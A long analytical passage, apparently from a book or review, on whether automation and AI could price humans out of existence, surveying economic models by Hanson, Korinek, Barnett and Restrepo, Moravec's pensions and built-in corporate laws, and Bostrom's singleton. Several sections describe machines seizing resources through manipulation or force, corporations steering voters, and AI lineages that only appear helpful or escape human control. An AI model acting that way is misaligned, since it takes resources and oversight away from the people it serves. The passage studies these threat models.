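People are priced out of existence only when their income from all sources falls below the price of the food, shelter and energy they need. Unemployment alone does not cause this, because people without jobs can live on pensions, rent or, as Moravec pointed out, dividends from a company that employs no humans. Even full-time workers can be priced out if prices rise faster than pay.

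Suppose a person's income is 50 times the price of subsistence and grows by 2 percent a year, while that price grows by 5 percent. After t years, the ratio of income to price is 50 × (1.02/1.05)^t, which falls below 1 after about 135 years. By then the income has grown more than 14-fold, but the price has grown about 725-fold. Someone who starts out ten times richer can afford subsistence for only about 79 years longer.

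Now suppose the person owns a share of the robot economy, and the income from it grows by 5 percent a year. The income then stays at 50 times the price of subsistence forever. Even if only one-fiftieth of the original income comes from the robot economy and keeps pace with prices, that part alone will always cover subsistence.

The outcome therefore depends on who owns the robots and the land. Moravec knew of an early-1980s proposal by James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Pensions paid from taxes on robot companies could have a similar effect without making anyone an owner.

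### Hanson's model of machine workers

Robin Hanson, who also modeled the race to colonize space, studied what intelligent machines would do to wages. Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, started from a standard model of economic growth:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Hanson's main change was to divide labor into human workers, H, and machines intelligent enough to replace them, U, so that L = H + U.

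At first such machines are too expensive, so U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, which rises with output per person. Ordinary computers help raise the wage because they complement human labor, meaning they make it more productive.

Computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually it pays to buy machines that are substitutes for people. Investors buy them until a worker's wage is just enough to repay the cost of a machine:

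wage = P × (i + d)

Here P is the price of a computer, i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. If i and d stay constant, wages fall as fast as computer prices. With computer prices halving every two years, a wage of 50 times subsistence would fall below subsistence in a little over 11 years, even if food prices did not rise.

Meanwhile, with parameter values that Hanson considered conservative, annual economic growth would rise from 4.3 percent to 45 percent, so output would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. People who owned a constant fraction of all capital could become rich very quickly while wages collapsed. *What the Future Holds*, an account of a conversation with Hanson, quotes his prediction that the small minority of future humans who aren't robots might keep a high standard of living, while most of our descendants would live near subsistence.

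Hanson also modeled a case where people pay extra for service by a human. If such jobs keep labor's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, wages keep rising with total output, which then doubles every 27 months. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, raises the similar possibility that work dependent on human relationships could stay scarce and therefore valuable. This requires customers who want that work and can pay for it. Human owners of robot companies might be such customers, but the robots in Moravec's 1993 essay would not.

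In another version, machines take over one kind of job at a time, and wages can rise for a long time before they fall. Two centuries of rising wages are therefore weak evidence that they will keep rising. Hanson estimated that machines could go from doing 25 percent of job types to 75 percent in four years if output per person grew by 22 percent a year and people's advantage over machines were three times as large in some jobs as in others.

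Hanson's model is a better explanation of how wages could collapse than of the bidding Moravec described. Its exponents add up to only 0.77, so doubling every input in the equation raises output by about 71 percent. One would expect this if something else, such as land, did not double, but the equation omits land and nobody in the model pays rent.

### Korinek's competition for scarce resources

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, added the missing resource to his equations. He usually avoids treating people as the only ones an economy serves. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business, 2019), he describes humans and intelligent machines as two kinds of entity that supply labor and absorb resources. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he explains, but food and electricity play the same economic role.

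Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, expressed this as:

X_h + X_m = Y = F(A_h L_h, A_m L_m, T)

X_h and X_m are the amounts of output that humans and machines absorb, L_h and L_m are their labor, and A_h and A_m are their productivity. T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land. When machines are unproductive, supporting them leaves less for humans. More productive machines can produce more than they absorb, so both populations can benefit, but only up to a point.

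Suppose, using invented figures, that machines do all the work on a fixed area of land. N machines produce 20√N units of output a year, and each machine needs 1 unit a year to keep running. A hundred machines produce 200 units and use 100, leaving 100 for people. Four hundred machines produce 400 units and use all of them.

If people own the land, they will stop at 100 machines, because each additional machine would add less than it costs to run. Competition between human landowners doesn't change this. If machines own the land and spend everything they earn on building more machines, their number will grow to 400 and people will get nothing. Both cases use the same technology and differ only in who owns the land.

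Korinek thought machines could gain control of resources legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, through manipulation or force. He concluded that an economy run by machines for machines is possible, and that the danger to humanity comes from the scarcity of things nobody can reproduce. According to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks, this would reverse a change that came with the Industrial Revolution. For most of history before then, land was the bottleneck and human workers were easy to replace.

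His evidence that the competition has already begun is weaker. In the 2019 account, he treats Google and Facebook as early examples of artificially intelligent agents because they spend heavily on server farms and grow much faster than the rest of the economy. Their spending shows that resources can flow to machines, but people own these companies and receive their profits, so the machines are not yet acquiring resources for themselves.

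### How much land a wage can rent

The researcher Matthew Barnett made a similar argument in a newsletter for Epoch AI, an American research group. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean technology that can replace human workers in every task. His equation is:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L now counts human and machine workers together, K is capital, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively. If labor and capital both double but land does not, output rises by only 87 percent and wages fall by about 7 percent. A 7 percent improvement in technology would roughly offset the fall in wages.

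Barnett thought productivity growth could keep wages high for many years after AGI arrives, but not forever. Growth of just 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding workers to the same land will lower wages. In a purely human economy, wages can't stay below subsistence for long because workers die and labor becomes scarce. Machines could keep working for less than a human needs to live on, so wages could stay below that level.

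The equation has a further consequence that fits Moravec's argument closely. In a competitive market, the wage is aY/L and the rent on a unit of land is cY/W. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of land that a wage can rent:

land per wage = (a/c) × (W/L)

The amount of land that a wage can rent does not depend on technology or capital, and it halves each time the number of workers doubles. Someone whose wage could rent 50 times the land needed for food would run short after fewer than six doublings, unless farmers learned to grow food on less land. They probably would, but there is a limit, since a human body needs about 100 watts of food energy under any technology. Wages could therefore buy more and more phones or medicines but less and less land for housing and food.

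The result depends on the equation's assumption that land always earns the same share of output. If machines could easily replace land with something else, rents would rise more slowly. Barnett guessed that wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100 years, but these odds cannot be derived from the equation. He did not expect people to starve, since they could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

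### Why comparative advantage may not save wages

Many economists answer such predictions with the principle of comparative advantage. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because each can specialize in the work for which it gives up the least other output.

In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour of work as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in the same hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient while the computer does the engineering, since together they produce $2,200. If the computer saw the patient and the doctor did nothing, they would produce $1,000.

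But the human doctor's appointment is still worth only $200. With eight appointments a day, the doctor can earn at most $1,600. If robot companies have pushed the daily price of food, fuel and housing up to $2,000, the doctor can't survive on that income, even though every appointment benefits both sides. Korinek likewise says in AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek* that under the theory both sides can gain from exchange, but neither is guaranteed a living from it.

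Competition from robots need not eliminate every job, but people might keep their jobs and earn too little to live on. One objection in a discussion of the essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* is that robots costing a twentieth as much as people would take every job, because companies that refused to use them would go bankrupt. But if wages also fell to a twentieth of their previous level, companies would have less reason to replace anyone.

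Smith accepts that comparative advantage offers no guarantee. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived. Their food had become cheaper, but the city land for their stables and the human time needed to look after them had become too expensive.

Smith argues that people are safe if the scarcest thing AI needs is something people don't need, such as computer chips. Companies would then save their limited computing power for its most valuable uses and pay people to do the rest. He points out that the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so obstacles other than energy seem to be limiting chip production. If companies could make unlimited chips just by using more energy, AI and people would compete for the same resource, and people would lose this protection. Smith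 therefore favors legal limits on the land and energy data centers can use.

A shortage of chips is a good reason to expect human work to keep its value while chips are hard to make. It is a much weaker reason for the machines Moravec had in mind, because a robot economy with full closure could build its own chip factories from raw materials and sunlight. The shortage would last only until the robots had built enough factories, after which the limits would be matter, energy and space.

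### Restrepo's economy without scarce land

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reached a more hopeful conclusion about wages. He assumed that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power grows without limit. He distinguished bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing food and energy is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

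Machines eventually take part in all bottleneck work. If there is no other kind, output becomes:

Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output per unit of computing power. A worker earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. If replacing someone would take $40 worth of computing an hour, that person earns $40 an hour, no matter how large the economy grows.

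Labor's share of income, H/(Q + H), approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that one human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion people would then earn about one part in 10²⁶ of all income, and nearly everything else would go to the owners of computers.

Some supplementary work might stay entirely human, because the computing power needed to do it would be more valuable elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that most jobs aren't important enough to automate. But wages for these jobs would not keep growing, because companies would automate them if pay rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do the work.

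Wages can be high even when labor receives a tiny share of income. Suppose output is K + √(K × L), where K is capital and L is labor. Capital can produce without workers, but each worker still makes it more productive. With one unit of labor, raising capital from 100 to 10,000 raises the wage from 5 to 50, while labor's share falls from 4.5 to 0.5 percent. Trammell describes this kind of economy in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Wages can also rise while labor's share falls well before full automation. In the baseline version of a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), 10 percent more AI capital lowers labor's share by about 1 percent but raises wages by about 0.35 percent.

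Restrepo argued that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If some of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as before, they would produce as much as they used to. In a competitive economy, they would move only if they could produce more there than outside, so those who stay outside must earn at least their old wages.

Restrepo's assumptions differ most from Moravec's on which resources are scarce. His argument works if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, because then people can set up the zone without taking anything from the machines. If they also need fields and fuel, they have to outbid the robot companies, and Restrepo acknowledges that "the logic breaks down". The value of A settles at a constant in his model, but if land were scarce, each extra computer would add less output than the one before, and wages would fall along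 with the value of computing power.

He gives two reasons to think workers' losses would still be limited. AGI could help increase the supply of land and energy, and people own land as well as their labor. Even if wages fell, the total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise. This answers Moravec's argument for humanity as a whole, provided people still own the land, but it does not help a tenant who owns none and has to pay the higher rent.

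In a published discussion of Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) called the benefits to workers "much less assured". They noted that minerals, space and energy might limit growth. They also noted that Restrepo compared full automation with no automation, although the economy is already partly automated, so workers could end up better off than with no automation but worse off than today. The owners of AI companies might also gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

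### How people could lose their share

If humans own the robots and the land, rising rents make them richer, so Moravec's conclusion requires that they never owned enough or that they lose what they have. They could lose it by spending too much. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all capital, earn 5 percent a year on it, spend 3 percentage points of that and reinvest the other 2. Machines own the remaining 1 percent, earn the same return and reinvest all of it. The machines' share reaches half after about 159 years, even though human wealth grows every year. If the price of land keeps up with the machines' wealth, human incomes grow by 2 percent a year while the price of subsistence grows by 5 percent, as in the first example.

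Humans can be priced out of existence this way only if machines own property for themselves. When a robot company belongs to human shareholders, its reinvested profits belong to them too, and their share does not shrink. Smith lists machines demanding ownership as one of his worries about AI. In Moravec's scenario, the orphaned companies in space already have ownership because their human owners have gone bankrupt.

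People who own enough land to feed themselves are better protected, because they don't have to pay the market price for land. They could turn down every offer and live as before, even if rents rose a thousandfold. But a property tax based on the land's market value could still force them to sell.

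## Taxes, built-in laws and dependence as protection for humans

Moravec did not think robots would wipe out humanity soon after overtaking it. He expected taxes to keep people alive. *The Age of Robots* describes how people could live well around 2050, when companies with no human employees would produce nearly everything. Only humans would vote, and they would tax the companies to pay everyone a pension. The companies' software would contain laws that the companies wanted to obey. Anyone who chose to become a powerful machine would have to leave Earth. In a 1995 Wired interview archived by Elon University, he called creating these machines and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does."

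### Votes and pensions

Moravec saw no reason to let robots vote. The vote would be one of the few advantages people still had, and they would use it mainly to protect their income. He expected people to feel little guilt about ruling over superior minds, since engineers could design robots to enjoy serving.

The pension could grow out of existing programs. Social Security in the United States already transfers money from workers to retirees, and Moravec expected general taxes to subsidize it as the baby-boom generation aged. A government could gradually replace that money with taxes on robot companies and lower the retirement age "towards birth". Everyone would then have an income, including people without jobs or shares.

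The pension would also give companies a reason to please people. Moravec thought taxes would be a company's biggest expense and human customers its main source of income. If a government collects $1 trillion from robot companies and pays it out to citizens, the companies have to sell things that citizens want in order to get the money back. Those that fail go bankrupt, so this is a breeder scenario in which customers select which companies survive. That selection would weaken if companies could earn enough from each other to pay their taxes without selling anything to people.

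High taxes would be hard to maintain. Robot companies would operate worldwide, while the small communities that Moravec expected to replace large countries would set their own taxes. He accepted that taxing too heavily would drive companies away from a community, and thought people would learn to expect less. But if one community halved its tax rate to attract factories, its neighbors would have to do the same or lose their own factories, and pensions would shrink everywhere. Companies could also move easily, because an automated factory does not need a trained local workforce.

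Voting might stop protecting humans if companies learned to manipulate voters. Moravec expected companies to study their customers so closely that they could steer them "like adults redirecting toddlers". He was writing about shopping, but a company that could steer shoppers this way could presumably persuade voters to lower its taxes.

### Laws inside the machines

Fines and inspections might not work on a company much cleverer than its inspectors. Moravec therefore wanted to control companies' goals. He imagined that very powerful programs would make a company's plans, while much simpler ones rated outcomes as good or bad. Lawmakers would write the law into the simpler programs.

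Moravec modeled the built-in laws on the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. He suggested a much longer version, perhaps all of corporate law, with human rights included and weights for settling conflicts between rules. A company built this way would not want to cheat and would die rather than break the law.

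A company with built-in laws might still follow them in ways nobody intended. Moravec expected some "creative interpretations" and thought lawmakers would need time to tune the laws to correct them. For example, if a law forbade companies to raise the price of food, a company could stop selling food and use its land for something more profitable without breaking the law. People would have to notice and close each loophole, and competition would make this harder because a company that found a profitable one would grow and others would copy it.

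Moravec added "police" clauses to suppress the occasional rogue company. These would make other companies refuse to deal with it or, if necessary, attack it. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown companies split into competitors, so that no single company became too powerful. Other clauses would limit the powers that companies could sell to people, since a person with a grudge could otherwise buy a superhuman weapon.

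The police clause would require companies to cooperate against outlaws, while the antitrust clause would forbid them to cooperate against their customers. A group of companies might get around the antitrust clause by treating an honest rival as an outlaw. If a large company is split and both halves keep its software, the split is also a form of reproduction. Only companies that have grown very large would reproduce this way, so a rule meant to limit power could help select for expansion.

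### Exile for people who become machines

Built-in laws would bind companies but not people, so a person who replaced their body and brain with machinery could become as powerful as a company without being bound by those laws. Moravec thought that if such replacement were banned, some people would do it in secret, with "very ugly confrontations" when others found out.

He proposed a compromise under which people could improve their health, looks, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. To go further, they would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would receive enough money to set up a comfortable home in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might allow one copy of the person to stay behind, altered so that it preferred to stay.

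The rule protects Earth only from people who agree to go. Someone who wanted power over other humans would still have a reason to convert in secret and stay. The rule also rewards the least restrained beings for settling where nobody supervises them, and they become some of the Exes who later threaten the planet.

Companies that began with good laws would join them. On Earth, voters could keep correcting the built-in laws as companies changed, but Moravec admitted that the laws would lose their effect on divisions orphaned in space. He suggested expanding the police clauses into a planetary defense, though he expected Earth's guards to fall behind the Exes. His scheme could plausibly make the first decades of automation comfortable, but it would protect humans much less in the long run, because it keeps Earth safe partly by sending the most dangerous machines elsewhere.

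### Governments that no longer need their citizens

The pension also requires a government that keeps paying it. Moravec thought the rich oil states of Arabia showed how this could work. In Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, foreign workers did the jobs he expected robots to do later. Within a generation, most citizens had free health care, free education and either an undemanding government job or welfare. Most of them seemed happy to him.

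*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases a warning on the same kind of country, which political scientists call a "rentier state". Its government lives mainly on outside income, such as oil revenue, instead of taxing its citizens. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and has less reason to listen to anyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments have served their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Countries invested in schools when they needed skilled workers and extended political rights when they needed motivated armies. AI could remove all these needs. Automated companies would pay the taxes, and machines could replace the police and soldiers who today can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but a government that ignored the voters would lose little revenue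 and have little reason to fear a revolt.

A pension could make this worse. Governments now depend on citizens for money, but if everyone lived on a pension, that dependence would be reversed, and officials could threaten to cut off a region that voted against them. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue, but they expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The measures would work only if countries coordinated. Otherwise, countries that limited AI to protect their citizens could fall behind countries whose people had already lost their power.

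The oil states are suggestive evidence, though hereditary rulers governed them before anyone found oil there. Norway also has large oil revenues, but it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so countries with strong elections and courts might keep them. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if all three needs disappeared together.

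*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes forecasts of this kind for assuming that technology will advance without interruption while people lose power. This is a fair objection to a confident forecast, because strikes, unrest or a collapse in consumer spending could slow the development of AI. The delay would give people time to respond, but it would help only if they used it to secure their position.

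### Bostrom's case for a single authority

A government that sincerely protected its people could still lose out to governments that did not. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considered what might happen if competition favored beings whose lives contained nothing of value. Many of his examples involve uploads, software copies of human minds that could duplicate themselves almost instantly.

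In one scenario, uploads start paying specialized programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words and finally to make their personal decisions. More efficient rivals displace uploads that insist on doing these things themselves. Eventually the economy could be enormously productive but contain no conscious beings. In another scenario, workers remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive tasks, because humor, love, art and play no longer help anyone compete.

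Bostrom used the word "eudaemonic" for beings that keep their consciousness and such interests. Rivals might take these beings' resources until the beings died out. Eudaemonic beings might instead survive, perhaps without falling in number, but with an ever smaller share of the world's wealth. He thought even this would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

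Bostrom doubted that anyone could stop the rivals from arising. Software can check its copies for errors, but new combinations of mental modules, or ordinary learning, could still produce unexpected kinds of mind. Some people alive today would also willingly copy themselves and give up their leisure to get ahead. He therefore proposed changing which types succeed. Fitness depends on laws and institutions as well as on nature, so a government could tax efficient but empty minds and subsidize eudaemonic ones.

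This policy would slow a country's growth. Suppose two equally rich countries could both grow by 5 percent a year, but one grows by only 4 percent because it supports eudaemonic minds. After about 230 years, that country has a tenth of their combined wealth, even though it is more than 8,000 times richer than when it started. It might abandon the policy much earlier if it foresaw this. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. Because a singleton has no outside competitors, it can adopt policies that slow its growth without falling behind.

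A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom adds that it could even be a shared moral code, if its followers gave each other preferential treatment. Any of these could stop communities from undercutting each other's taxes on robot companies.

A singleton would also need a way to govern distant colonies, where Moravec expected laws to fade. Bostrom suggested giving all colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws, including a law that their offspring must share this desire. As technology improved, stricter checks would push each colony's chance of defecting toward zero. That chance would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rose. If the number of colonies doubled each generation while each colony's chance of defecting only halved, the expected number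 of defections per generation would stay the same, and one would eventually happen. Bostrom noted that a singleton could also delay colonizing space until it had reliable methods of control.

Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could succeed is too strong if defenders have a large advantage. A country with a tenth of the world's wealth can preserve its way of life indefinitely if nobody can take that tenth away. Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic beings could keep their property forever, but he did not show that they would lose it. He claimed only that we have no strong reason to assume competition won't lead to such a future.

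Bostrom acknowledged that this remedy also carries a serious risk, because a singleton could become an oppressive regime that was global and permanent. People could not flee it, as they can flee a bad government today, and no rival could defeat it or show that another system works better. It might also have no need for its citizens' labor, taxes or military service, so Kulveit and colleagues' objection would apply to it fully.

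### Butler's hope that machines would be kind

People would need less protection if machines had reasons of their own to treat them well. Samuel Butler suggested such a reason in his 1863 letter to The Press, the Christchurch newspaper. He thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that machines would "treat us kindly" because they would depend on us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce.

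Butler also saw that this protection might end, because machines would depend entirely on humans only until they could reproduce by themselves. He thought that day was remote but possible, since people had an interest in bringing it about. He repeated the argument in *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel about a country that has banned machines, this time as the view of people who accept "so dishonourable a future".

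Dependence gives machines a reason to keep humans alive, but not by itself a reason to treat them well, as the comparison with animals illustrates. Farmers depend on their hens, yet many keep them in cages, because the hens' comfort matters to the business only if it affects the eggs. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy run by AI to cattle on an industrial farm, which live in a system they neither understand nor influence.

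### When helping humans would pay

Lo and Zhao studied Butler's conjecture mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026). Their model contains lineages of AI copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. A helpful copy uses part of its resources to provide a service to humans, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to make more copies. Lineages differ in how often their copies help, and later copies inherit their lineage's tendency to help.

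Dependence on humans does not by itself favor helpful lineages. If the services of helpful lineages make people richer and people then build more data centers, self-directed lineages can use the new data centers too, without having contributed to them.

Robots can benefit from helping humans if humans choose which copies to rescue. The copies in a lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can disable all of them at once. If people then restore the copies that have helped them, helping works like insurance. It puts a lineage at a slight disadvantage in normal times but helps it recover after a disaster.

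In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, a disaster strikes one generation in 20 on average. In a normal generation, a self-directed copy leaves 2 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.8. After a disaster, people restore every helpful copy and no others. The table compares four lineages over 100 generations that include five disasters.

| Share of copies that help | Growth in a normal generation | Growth in a disaster | Final size, with the half-helpful lineage as 1 |
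|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 0 | 0 |
| 10 percent | × 1.98 | × 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 50 percent | × 1.9 | × 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 percent | × 1.8 | × 1 | 0.19 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the first disaster, then dies out. The lineage that always helps is fully protected against disasters but gives up too much growth. The half-helpful lineage does best, although none of its copies has to care about people or plan for disasters.

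In general, if people give AIs no extra rewards in normal times, selection favors this share of helpful copies:

share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)a/(2s − 1)

Here p is the chance of a disaster in each generation, and c is the fraction of its resources that a helpful copy gives up. The accuracy of human targeting is s, which must be above one half. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. The AIs' capacity to restore themselves, as a fraction of humans' capacity to restore them, is a. The favored share is 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1.

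The first term is the value of the insurance, the second is the loss from human mistakes, which protect some self-directed copies too, and the third is the loss from self-repair, which makes human help less valuable. If p is 0.02 and c is 0.10, the share is 20 percent when targeting is perfect and the AIs cannot restore themselves. It falls to about 15 percent when targeting is 95 percent accurate, and to about 4 percent if the AIs also have a tenth of the humans' capacity for repair.

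Each loss can eliminate helpful behavior on its own. With the same p and c, selection favors no helpful copies if targeting is less than about 86 percent accurate, even when the AIs depend entirely on humans for repair. It also favors none once the AIs' capacity for repair reaches about 20 percent of the humans' capacity, even when targeting is perfect.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways in which these limits could be crossed. A lineage might invest in self-repair, and if the same resources give it more protection that way than by helping people, selection switches entirely from helping to self-repair. A growing AI population could also spread a fixed amount of human help too thinly. People might also fail to do their part, because checking which AIs have been helpful takes effort and those who don't check can still benefit. Butler's protection would be weakest against the robot economy Moravec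 imagined, which could make its own spare parts.

### Why some help may not be enough

Even when selection favors some helpful behavior, the amount depends on what benefits the AI lineage and may be less than humans need. In Lo and Zhao's model, helpful copies raise human population growth and self-directed copies lower it. Both effects strengthen as the number of AIs per person rises.

Suppose a helpful copy does as much good as a self-directed copy does harm, and the effect of AIs can grow without limit. If AIs can also outgrow humans without human help, humans survive only if at least half of the copies are helpful. With the values of p and c above, selection favors at most 20 percent helpful copies, so the human population eventually shrinks toward zero even though a minority of AIs still helps it.

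Complete dependence offers people some protection even then. If AIs cannot repair themselves at all and a smaller human population can repair less, each disaster does more damage to the AIs as humans decline. Their harmful influence then falls, which keeps the human population from shrinking to zero. This supports a weaker version of Butler's hope, that machines that cannot survive without people may harm them badly but cannot wipe them out and continue to flourish.

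In between, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of disasters, each with the same starting conditions and with AIs that could partly repair themselves. In 52 percent of the sequences, helpful behavior reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. Early disasters could help humans by slowing the AIs' growth while humans built up their capacity to repair and reward the AIs.

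Humans can also directly control which AIs spread, but Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, strong penalties can favor AIs that only appear helpful or that escape control.

The model is better evidence about which conditions matter than about what will happen. Lo and Zhao assumed the effects of AI on human population growth instead of deriving them from a model of the economy, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions. Nobody knows how often whole families of AIs will fail together, or how accurately people will reward helpful AIs.

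Their calculations do suggest how quickly good behavior could fade once people stopped rewarding it. Suppose helping uses up 5 percent of a lineage's resources in each AI generation, disasters are rare, and 50 AI generations pass in one human generation. If people no longer favor helpful copies, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to a self-directed one falls to about 8 percent of its starting value in that time. Moravec's orphaned companies might lose their built-in laws in much the same way if obeying those laws put them at any disadvantage.

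## Whether being replaced by robots would be a loss

Moravec expected humanity's protections to fail eventually, and he didn't mind, because he thought of the robots as our descendants. Other writers accepted much of his forecast but judged it very differently. Evidence about evolution or prices cannot settle whether the outcome would be good, but several arguments on that question depend on how selection would change the machines.

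### The robots as children

In *Robot*, Moravec wrote that intelligent machines would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values, so people could see them as "children of our minds". He told Platt that they would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. He also thought that a comet, an incurable disease or a change in the Sun would eventually destroy humanity if it stayed biological, but that its mechanical descendants could survive.

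He stressed that nobody would force robots on people. They would buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that talks like a person. But people could choose each robot without choosing to be replaced, and in the same interview he said that progress "is inflicted on people".

The comparison with children has a more serious flaw. Parents usually die of old age, not because their children need the room. Moravec expected the machines' takeover of the Earth to be "swift and painless", but if grown children painlessly killed their parents to get the house, nobody would call it an ordinary change of generations. Some early readers were appalled, including Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, who called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

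Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reached a similar view in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He pointed out that surgeons already replace worn-out organs and predicted that people would eventually replace every part of the brain too. He thought the brain badly needed improving. In experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer, people never learned more than about 2 bits of information per second for long. At 12 hours a day for 100 years, that adds up to about 3 billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. An artificial brain might think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem as long as a year.

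People who improved themselves this way would become machines, so Minsky saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He concluded that robots would inherit the Earth, "but they will be our children".

This combines two cases. Someone who replaces a brain piece by piece may survive as the same person. A machine built from scratch in a factory is somebody new, and its existence does not help a person who dies without an artificial brain. Minsky asked what such mind-children should know, how many should be made, and who should decide, but left these questions open. In Moravec's scenario, humans could answer them only for the first few generations, because the machines would design the later ones.

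### What the machines would have to inherit

Human children resemble their parents without anyone planning it, because they inherit genes that build the same kind of body with the same basic feelings. Even a rebellious son feels pain and usually loves somebody. Machines would not inherit our genes, so the claim that they are our heirs depends on what else they receive from us.

Human memories would take little space to store. By Landauer's estimate, the lifetime memories of 8 billion people would fit on about 3 million one-terabyte disks. But the estimate covers only what people can reproduce in tests, and nobody knows how to read memories out of a brain. Moravec thought that distant successors could recreate our whole civilization by tracing the movements of atoms backward in time. This seems doubtful, because some of the necessary information has left the Earth as light, which no machine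 could catch.

Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* ends with Moravec imagining minds in space that absorb everything they meet and preserve it in simulations as "living memories". The people in these simulations might not notice any change, but they would last only as long as their hosts chose to run them. Moravec expected that preserving them would take very few resources. If so, selection would do little to eliminate or maintain the habit.

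Values are harder to preserve than records. Suppose that concern for humans neither helps nor hinders a machine, but each redesign has a 1 in 1,000 chance of removing it and nothing restores it. After 1,000 redesigns, about 37 percent of the lineages would still have it. If the concern also slowed a lineage's growth, that share would fall further. Moravec's slowly evolving constitutions would only delay the loss. Curiosity and fair dealing are more likely to last because they can help a machine succeed. The successors might therefore keep much of human science and commercial law while losing any interest in human beings.

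Whether being replaced would be a loss may depend most on whether the robots were conscious. If they felt nothing, they could continue our mathematics and music, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Moravec told Blair that a robot that models its own behavior would describe itself as loving or afraid, and he thought this came very close to human consciousness. But a machine might give the same description without feeling anything. Selection acts on what machines do, so it could not favor feeling machines over unfeeling ones that behaved identically. If feeling used extra energy, selection would work against it, as in Bostrom's scenario of an economy without conscious beings. Feeling would be sure to survive only if intelligence required it, and nobody knows whether it does.

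In *Should The Future Be Human?*, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly would want successors to be conscious, to be distinct individuals, and to have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He notes that even an AI that cared only about making paperclips would study physics to make them better, but that art might not arise so easily. The successors Moravec described might also fail to be distinct individuals. He told Blair that it would be hard to draw a strict line between one mind and a community of minds.

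### Merging with the machines

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that people would add computers to their brains and later move their minds into software. He expected that by 2099 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers, and so no rival species to replace humans. If he was right, the winners of the competition would be people or what people had become.

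But Kurzweil also expected that people without implants couldn't take a meaningful part in conversations with people who had them. Anyone who refused to merge with machines, or couldn't afford to, would still face far more capable rivals.

People who did merge might not keep much of their old selves. Suppose a brain's capacity stays fixed, while an implant starts with the same capacity and doubles it every year. After 10 years the brain supplies less than a thousandth of the combined capacity, and after 20 years about a millionth. Someone competing with other merged minds would have little practical reason to keep the brain.

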